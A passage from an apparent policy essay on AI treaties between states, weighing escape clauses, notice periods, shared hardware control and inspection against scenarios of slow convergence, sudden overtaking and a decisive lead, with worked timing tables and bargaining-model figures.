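How well the features worked would depend heavily on whether the lead shrank slowly, vanished suddenly, or was about to become permanent. The assessments in the table are inferences from the models and case histories.

| Feature | Slow convergence | Sudden overtaking | Decisive lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape clause | Deals with temporary emergencies | Helps if the limits rise automatically | Gives the leader legal cover for a final push |
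| Expiry or review date | Works at ordinary intervals | Comes too late unless terms last only months | Matters only if it arrives before the lead is secure |
| Updating votes | Can follow a schedule | Change after the event | Lose their force once the leader can ignore them |
| Flexible membership | Brings in newly capable states | Becomes more expensive as the rival advances | Leaves the others with little to offer |

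If convergence is slow, the founder's fair share might fall from 60 to 50 percent over five years. That is the pace in the original drift example, so an ordinary five-yearly review would be enough. The bargaining models also suggest that such a gradual decline is manageable. The danger is that the founder uses its power to block rule changes to keep its old privileges, as the permanent members of the Security Council have done. A scheduled transfer of votes, agreed at the start, would reduce that danger.

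A rival that overtakes suddenly is harder to handle. Suppose a rival outside the agreement already has the chips, builds a data center in four months and then trains a new model in three, finishing in month 7. The leading member already has a data center and also needs three months for training, but it must serve its notice period first.

| Notice period | If the leader gives notice at once | If it learns of the project two months late |
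|---|---|---|
| None | Finishes in month 3, four months ahead | Finishes in month 5, two months ahead |
| 4 months | Finishes in month 7, at the same time | Finishes in month 9, two months behind |
| 12 months | Finishes in month 15, eight months behind | Finishes in month 17, ten months behind |

Even with four months' notice, the leader must learn of the project almost immediately to avoid falling behind. An automatic trigger, like the one for gun sizes in the 1936 naval treaty, would be faster. Members of an AI regime could agree that the training limit rises for everyone once an outsider passes it. With flexHEGs, the approvers might sign the necessary update in advance. This would protect the members' relative position but speed up the race, and a false alarm could start that race for no reason.

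A rival inside the agreement might overtake the leader without breaking any rule, because a limit on computation doesn't stop it from finding better methods. The former leader would still be bound by the limit, which would no longer protect its lead, and votes recalculated annually would reflect the change up to a year late. Admitting an outside rival early would avoid some of these problems. A rival that is still behind will ask for less, but the members will also have less reason to offer it a seat.

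### Whether any clause survives a decisive lead

Suppose the leading state is months away from AI that would let it dominate the others permanently. It can promise to share power, but in the two-period model a guarantee is credible only up to what the stronger side would lose in a breakdown, and a permanently dominant state would lose almost nothing. The other states can foresee this, so they may attack or start a desperate race before the lead becomes secure. Critics of AI treaties can reasonably conclude that no clause would survive.

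Aarne and Petrie's model gives the same answer if victory is valuable enough. If the value of victory (W) is 3 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, a state gains by defecting even with only a 38 percent chance of winning. Defecting would be unattractive at any odds of winning only if the chance of catastrophe exceeded two thirds.

The objection is correct about clauses that exist only on paper, but before the lead became decisive, other states could share physical control of the chips with the leader, so that it would lose much of its computing capacity if it left the agreement. If it could keep only a tenth of that capacity, three months of training would take 30 months. Aarne and Petrie expect lagging states to use this control mainly as leverage, to make the leader slow down or share its technology. But the leader has to accept the controls while it still needs the other states'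 cooperation, and the controls will fail if it has hidden chips or a way to bypass them.

Lagging states could also demand guarantees early. Aarne and Petrie distinguish a balance-of-power guarantee, which keeps any state from getting too far ahead, from a sovereignty guarantee, which lets the leader advance but has it promise not to threaten other states' security, for example by undermining their nuclear deterrents. A leader would much prefer the sovereignty guarantee because it would give up less. The others should be wary of it, since the leader might later develop weapons that nobody had thought to ban, and by then they would be too weak to object. They have the best chance of getting a balance-of-power guarantee while they still have military and economic leverage. The United States seems unlikely to offer one at present, since in November 2026 Bessent described its technological lead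 as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

Inspection would help if it exposed a breach while the other members could still respond. Aarne and Petrie argue that if chips reported almost in real time, a defector would have to secure its advantage within hours, which they did not find plausible in 2025. But the others would also need time to act after detecting a breach. If an advantage became permanent six months after a breach and inspectors found the breach after one month, the others would have five months, just enough to build a data center as fast as anyone has so far. If the advantage became permanent after three months, they would have two, and only measures already in place, such as shared control of the chips, could stop the defector.
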